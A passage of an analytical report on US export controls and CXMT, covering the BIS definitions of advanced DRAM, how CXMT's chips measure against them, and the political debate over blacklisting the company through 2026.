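The rest comes from the layout of the die. Cells fill about 51% of the G4 DDR5 die and 48% of the G3 LPDDR4X die, based on the number of bits multiplied by the cell area and ignoring spare cells. Amplifiers, control circuits and external connections take up the remaining space. These differ between phone and PC chips, and a die with more bits can spread some of them over a larger array. Two products made on the same process can therefore have different densities. Cell area is a better guide to the process, but measuring it requires a microscope, while density can be calculated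 from the capacity and size of the die.

### The new definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the half-pitch test on 2 December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) counted DRAM as advanced if its cell area was less than 0.0019 µm² or its density exceeded 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS explained that under the old wording, factories could pack in more memory by using more compact cells or stacking dies, without reducing the half-pitch. For example, a 4F² cell like the one in CXMT's paper would cover 0.0018 µm² at 21 nanometres, less than a 6F² cell at 18, but the old test would not have caught it. BIS also wanted the new definition to include HBM.

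The new definition no longer covered G4, a die that TechInsights put at 16 nanometres, although BIS had written that it did not intend to change the current impact of the controls. BIS had taken the new numbers from an industry roadmap, in which an 18-nanometre half-pitch corresponded to a cell area of 0.00194 µm², exactly the 6F² value. Rounding this down to 0.0019 excluded even the ideal 18-nanometre cell. Actual cells are larger, and G4 had a cell area of 0.0020 µm² and a density of 0.239.

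BIS corrected this within weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledged that the roadmap described a theoretical model and not the DRAM that factories produced. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply by the end of that month. It counts DRAM as advanced if it meets any one of three criteria:

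- a cell area of less than 0.0026 µm²
- a density of more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die

The table applies the successive definitions to three CXMT dies. The first is an 8-gigabit DDR4 die that TechInsights analysed in *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*. The G3 cell area is estimated from the 20% reduction, and the 2022 results use TechInsights' feature size as the half-pitch.

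| | First DDR4 | G3 LPDDR4X (Tecno) | G4 DDR5 (Gloway) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature size | 22 nm | 18.0 nm | 16.0 nm |
| Cell area | 0.0045 µm² | about 0.0025 µm² | 0.0020 µm² |
| Density of the die | 0.102 Gb/mm² | 0.179 Gb/mm² | 0.239 Gb/mm² |
| October 2022 limit | not advanced | advanced (but not at 18.5 nm) | advanced |
| December 2024 definition | not advanced | not advanced | not advanced |
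| January 2025 definition | not advanced | probably advanced, by cell area | advanced, by cell area and density |

G4 clearly meets the January definition. G3 is close to the line. Its die is not dense enough to count as advanced, but its cell is probably small enough. The G3 cell would exceed 0.0026 µm² only if the true reduction between the two generations were above 23%, which is more than TechInsights reported. CXMT's disputed half nanometre could still matter. If G3's cells have the same proportions as G4's, a feature size of 18.0 nanometres gives an area of 0.00253 µm², which meets the definition, and 18.5 nanometres gives 0.00267 µm², which does not.

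The third criterion, the number of through-silicon vias, is aimed at HBM. Ordinary phone memory connects its dies with wires instead, so its count should be low. A low count would not exempt a chip that met either of the other two criteria.

The rule also allows for measuring the density of a whole package, by dividing its capacity by its footprint. The Tecno package holds 64 gigabits on 150 square millimetres, or 0.43 gigabits per square millimetre, which is more than twice the limit. Read literally, the rule would count this memory as advanced whatever its cell size. But it would also count eight 8-gigabit dies from a much older process as advanced if they were in a package that size, so it is unclear whether BIS would apply the package test to ordinary phone memory.

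BIS listed the change among "technical corrections" in its announcement, but acknowledged in the rule that the change would impose controls on DRAM factories that the December definition had missed. The rule also extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment going to any Chinese plant that produces advanced DRAM, even if the plant's owner is not on the Entity List.

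The G4 chip is evidence only about the plant that made it. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, but in December 2024 it added guidance that if one of two physically connected buildings makes advanced chips, suppliers should treat both as advanced unless they can show otherwise.

### The gap to the leading makers

In January 2025 TechInsights put CXMT three years behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, based on when their products appeared. The three leaders had started mass production of 16-gigabit DDR5 in 2021. The gap in process technology was wider. According to Li, Samsung and SK Hynix had introduced D1z, the generation TechInsights considers equivalent to CXMT's G4, in 2019. By the time G4 appeared, the leaders were making DDR5 at feature sizes of 12 to 14 nanometres. CXMT's G3 phone memory was one generation behind G4.

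Wang and colleagues report that CXMT was moving from G4 to G5 by June 2026. Li had earlier described G5 as a 15-nanometre process due to enter mass production in late 2026. Micron unveiled D1α in January 2021, and TechInsights measured it at 14 nanometres in *Micron D1α, '14 nm'! The Most Advanced Node Ever on DRAM!*. If G5 keeps to that schedule and size, CXMT will be more than five years behind Micron at a comparable node. TechInsights reports in *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* that Micron has since moved to D1γ, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV machines print finer patterns than older ones, and export controls prevent CXMT from obtaining them.

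CXMT's disadvantage also shows in its costs. Wang and colleagues estimate that it spends over 30% more per bit of DDR5 than the three leaders. They also estimate that it shipped 9% of the industry's bits in 2025, although it had 11 to 13% of the wafer capacity. Larger cells, lower yields and production lines that were still starting up would each explain part of that difference.

The products themselves have caught up faster. In August 2026, an overclocked kit with CXMT's DDR5 passed 9,000 megatransfers per second on an AMD system, according to TrendForce's *CXMT DDR5 Reportedly Tops 9,000 MT/s on AMD Platform* (2026). Less than a year earlier, CXMT had announced DDR5 rated at 8,000. Speed depends heavily on the interface circuits and the selection of good chips, so this result does not mean CXMT's memory cells are as small as its rivals'.

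## How Washington weighed blacklisting CXMT

### The dispute over Micron

Congress targeted CXMT well before the company announced any LPDDR5. Section 5949 of the defence bill it passed in December 2022 restricts federal agencies from buying electronics that contain CXMT chips, starting in December 2027. CXMT could still import chipmaking machines. Pressure to block these imports grew in the spring of 2023, when China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron.

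On 3 May 2023 Chuck Schumer (2023), then the Senate majority leader, wrote to Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence. He argued that Beijing was probably using the review to help CXMT gain market share and learn more about Micron's intellectual property. He also cited reports that the October 2022 factory rules would barely affect CXMT, leaving it free to use American tools. The government had put Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of flash storage, on the Entity List in December 2022, and Schumer wanted CXMT added too. Haines could not list a company herself, so he asked her for an urgent intelligence assessment, including of whether blacklisted companies were using CXMT's chips.

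The Chinese regulator ruled against Micron on 21 May, and Beijing barred operators of critical information infrastructure from buying its memory. In *Gallagher Statement on Micron Ban*, issued two days later, Gallagher (2023), the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, called for CXMT to be blacklisted immediately. He wanted to show Beijing that economic coercion would bring a quick response. He also wanted to keep all US technology from CXMT "regardless of specifications", which would have made the 18-nanometre limit irrelevant to the company.

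Gallagher and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Their letter appears in the committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge Commerce to Take Action Following CCP Micron Ban* (2023). They said CXMT's products were "widely understood to serve military and surveillance end uses" and that the company invested alongside the Chinese government and entities with military ties. They wanted a listing with footnote 4, which would also restrict certain foreign-made goods.

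The two chairmen did not name any military system that contained CXMT memory. They cited a report by the research firm Horizon Advisory and asked Raimondo whether it contained enough evidence for a listing and, if not, which facts her department would need. Adding a company to the Entity List requires specific facts about the threat that company poses, so Beijing's treatment of Micron was weak evidence about CXMT, though it may have been a good political reason to act.

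### Huawei's phone and the 2024 proposal

Bloomberg's *US Mulls Blacklisting CXMT to Further Curb China's Chip Advance* (8 March 2024) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was considering adding CXMT and five other Chinese companies to the list. Its unnamed sources stressed that the list of companies was not final. BIS declined to comment.

McCaul told Bloomberg that the planned sanctions were a response to Huawei's chip breakthrough. Huawei had released a 5G phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip in August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China. McCaul did not name CXMT, which makes memory, not processors. The likely connection is that US officials saw CXMT as part of Huawei's supply chain. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* cites a later Bloomberg report that Washington had considered listing CXMT and 11 other Huawei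 suppliers.

CXMT replied that it strictly complied with US export regulations and that its chips went into "everyday consumer products". This did not address the concern about what else the company might learn to make. Bloomberg also reported that Micron, a direct competitor, had funded an advocacy group that had long pushed for restrictions on CXMT, although this does not make the security concerns wrong.

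Nothing in the published letters and press reports suggests that the CXMT memory in Xiaomi phones prompted Washington to consider a blacklisting. The three appeals from 2023 predate the LPDDR5 launch. Bloomberg's report came just over three months after the launch and gave servers and smart vehicles as example uses of CXMT's chips. Lawmakers who called for a listing in May 2025 and July 2026 did not mention LPDDR5, Xiaomi or a TechInsights teardown either. Silicon UK mentions that Xiaomi validated the LPDDR5, but only as background on the company. Officials may still have discussed the chip privately.

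A teardown of a Huawei phone, rather than a Xiaomi one, affected the wider debate. In September 2023, TechInsights took apart the Mate 60 Pro and identified its 7-nanometre processor. The discovery was widely reported and may have contributed to the story about CXMT memory in a Xiaomi phone.

### Why the December 2024 list left out CXMT

The Bureau of Industry and Security added 140 entities to its Entity List on 2 December 2024, but CXMT was not among them. Most were Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and their subsidiaries. The additions also included chip factories and investment companies.

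A report in Fortune (2024) a few days earlier described this focus on toolmakers as a partial win for Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the main American suppliers of chipmaking equipment. They had argued for months that if Washington alone restricted important Chinese customers, they would lose the business to Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML. Those two were also lobbying their own governments, according to Stars and Stripes (2024), and US officials spent most of a year debating the measures and negotiating with other countries.

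CXMT was an especially valuable customer because it was expanding quickly. CSIS quotes a trade report that CXMT's capacity rose from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, with a target of 300,000. The think tank concludes that the equipment industry found the resulting sales too attractive to turn down. This is a plausible inference from the size of the market and the companies' lobbying, but no official has confirmed it.

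The other reported reason is pressure from Japan. Silicon UK, citing the South China Morning Post, says Japanese influence was partly responsible for the omission because Tokyo Electron is a major supplier to CXMT. Tokyo Electron earned 45% of its revenue in China in the six months from April 2024, so Japan had a motive. CSIS cites a similar report from DigiTimes but calls it unconfirmed. The DigiTimes sources worked in China's chip supply chain and may not have known what the Japanese government told the US government.

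CSIS also raises the possibility that Japan said it would keep licensing sales to CXMT even after a US listing. American toolmakers would then have lost a customer while CXMT kept buying Japanese machines. Greg Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis, says in ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that, more generally, the administration had to negotiate complex rules with several US agencies, American industry and allied governments, which limited how fast and aggressively it could act.

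The delay gave CXMT time to prepare. According to CSIS, CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in February 2024, shortly after American commentators suggested that HBM would be a logical next target. A later listing could restrict spare parts and servicing for those machines, but CXMT would keep the machines themselves.

### The HBM argument and the trade talks

By 2025 the argument for listing CXMT had shifted from Micron to AI. In a 12 May letter (U.S. Senate, 2025), Republicans James Risch and Mike Crapo and Democrats Schumer and Elizabeth Warren told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that leaving CXMT off the list was "increasingly untenable". They cited estimates that CXMT was only three years behind the leaders in HBM and planned to produce HBM3 by early 2026 and HBM3E soon after. They also wanted Lutnick to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so that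 CXMT could not turn to foreign technology instead.

The forecast was reasonable, given that CXMT had reached trial production of HBM3E by September 2026. Three of the four senators also had a local interest. Risch and Crapo represent Idaho, where Micron is headquartered, and Schumer represents New York, where it is building factories.

Also in May 2025, the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commerce Department had drawn up a list of Chinese chipmakers to blacklist, including CXMT, but that some officials wanted to wait because of trade talks with Beijing. If the report is right, the obstacle had changed from the objections of toolmakers and allies in December 2024 to the administration's own negotiations.

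### The lawsuit over the Pentagon list

The Defense Department placed CXMT on the Section 1260H list in January 2025. In February 2026 the department published a notice that would have removed the company, but withdrew the notice the same day. It kept CXMT on the list in its June update. CXMT sued the department on 28 August in a federal court in Washington, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026).

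CXMT argues that the decision was arbitrary, lacked evidence and violated its right to due process. It spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information, and says the department never adequately explained why it changed its mind after February. It denies any affiliation with the Chinese military. It also argues that its chips follow JEDEC's ordinary civilian standards, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. That last argument may not help much in court, because a company can qualify for the list without making military products.

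Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), expects CXMT's lawsuit to test whether the Pentagon can blacklist the company by citing broad ties to China's industry ministry and state-asset regulator. He believes recent rulings involving the lidar maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotech company WuXi AppTec show judges are willing to examine the government's evidence. In July 2026 Alibaba also won temporary relief from a lobbying restriction linked to the blacklist.

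Michael Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the administration was right to reissue the list in June and counted the return of CXMT and YMTC among its notable changes. *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that the list grew from 134 companies in January 2025 to 188 in June 2026 and now includes well-known civilian firms.

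A win for CXMT would not prevent the Commerce Department from putting it on the Entity List, which has its own legal test. But it would weaken one argument for listing the company, because lawmakers now cite the Pentagon designation in support of it.

### The memory shortage and Apple

In 2026 a memory shortage gave large American companies a reason to want CXMT's chips. *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), by the industry association SEMI, explains that manufacturers were moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM for data centres, leaving less for phones and laptops. Akhter's *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (2026) reports that by August DRAM prices had roughly quadrupled since the previous autumn. Dell and HP were evaluating CXMT's memory.

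In June, the Financial Times reported that Apple was seeking the US government's approval to buy from CXMT, according to *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026). By early July, Apple was testing the memory for devices sold in China (Constantin, 2026, *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips*). Neither the Entity List nor the Section 1260H list forbids a company from buying memory for consumer phones. Apple seems to have been worried about future sanctions, since Akhter writes that it wanted assurances that they would not cut off the supply.

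Micron opposed the purchases, and both it and Apple lobbied the White House, according to *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026). The dispute pitted President Trump's goal of cheaper goods against his goal of more domestic chip production.

Many in Congress sided against Apple. In a letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and the Democrat George Whitesides urged Lutnick not to authorise American purchases of Chinese memory and to speed up a formal review of CXMT for the Entity List (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026). They also proposed a ban on buying CXMT memory for AI systems, data centres, federal IT and critical infrastructure. As worded, that ban would not cover an iPhone sold in Shanghai. Stan's *Senators warn Apple off Chinese memory chips* (2026)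 reports that at the end of July a bipartisan group of senators urged Apple to drop its plan.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was also worried about prices. His letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), said the administration's approach to the shortage could raise prices and speed up the adoption of Chinese memory. Lutnick said in August that the administration opposed Apple's purchase plan, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL, but this did not put CXMT on the Entity List.

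CXMT still appears to be off the Entity List in early December 2026. On 12 November Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to bar the company from the US market and deny it American technology, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). No report of a listing has surfaced since, and a listing would be hard to miss because BIS publishes additions to the list.

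### The arguments over a listing

The most specific case for blacklisting CXMT is based on HBM. CSIS counts CXMT as one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to advanced HBM, and sees little point in banning HBM exports to China while selling China the machines to make its own. CXMT lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography, but this is less of an obstacle in memory than in processors. Micron was competitive without it and did not plan to use it until 2025. CXMT's defence that it makes standard consumer products is true of most of its output, but does not address what the company learns from making them.

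Blacklisting CXMT would add fewer restrictions now than when Schumer first asked for it. Since January 2025 the revised factory rule has covered plants that make CXMT's 16-nanometre G4 memory, so their suppliers already need licences. A listing would mainly extend the licence requirement to the company's older lines and, with footnote 5, to more foreign-made tools.

Past listings have had mixed results. Industry sources told CSIS that after YMTC was listed in 2022, its network still obtained most of the US equipment it wanted by buying through shell companies. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM maker under US sanctions, also increased production. The four senators cited Huawei as a case where listing had worked. CSIS provides some evidence that controls can limit production volume. SMIC, the blacklisted company that makes Huawei's processors, had hoped to produce hundreds of thousands of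 7-nanometre wafers a month but was still producing only the low tens of thousands in late 2024. However, SMIC also lacked extreme ultraviolet machines, so the listing was not the only constraint.

American toolmakers have a good argument against blacklisting CXMT when foreign competitors can replace them, because they would lose revenue without doing CXMT much harm. The argument is much weaker if Japan and the Netherlands impose the same restrictions, so their cooperation matters more than the wording of a US listing.

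A related worry is that restrictions encourage China to build its own tools. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has similarly warned that controls on AI chips could spur an ecosystem led by competitors. CSIS argues nearly the opposite about memory equipment. It says Chinese firms are surely reverse engineering imported machines, and that each type they can buy is one less they must develop before China can make HBM in volume. Both effects are probably real. A listing would give CXMT a stronger reason to buy Chinese tools, but continued imports would let it expand while those tools improve.

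Moolenaar and Whitesides also fear that subsidised Chinese memory will drive down prices until Western manufacturers cut investment, leaving the United States dependent on China. In 2024 CXMT was reportedly selling some DDR4 at half the price of comparable South Korean chips. But its gross margin reached 87% in the second quarter of 2026, so it was hardly dumping memory then. The danger is more likely to come after the shortage ends, when the factories built during it are still running.

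Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that Apple's orders and technical approval would help turn CXMT into a global competitor, even if every chip stayed in China. He supports blacklisting CXMT and acknowledges that Microsoft benefits from cheaper memory.

Buyers facing high prices have the opposite interest. CXMT is now big enough that a serious disruption to its output could affect the whole DRAM market, and a listing could slow its expansion and make its existing machines harder to maintain. SEMI, whose members include chipmakers and toolmakers, warned the administration against interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions, although it did not mention CXMT or directly oppose a listing. It favoured tax credits, easier permitting and more production in the United States and allied countries. Moolenaar and Whitesides also want more American and allied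 production, but new factories take years to build and would do little to lower Apple's current memory costs.

The military argument has the least public evidence. Moolenaar and Whitesides claim that every American purchase would directly subsidise the Chinese military's development of memory technology. CXMT denies any military affiliation, and the ties the Pentagon cites are to civilian state bodies. The government may hold classified evidence of military use, but the public case for a listing depends mainly on HBM and on how CXMT's expansion could affect its competitors.
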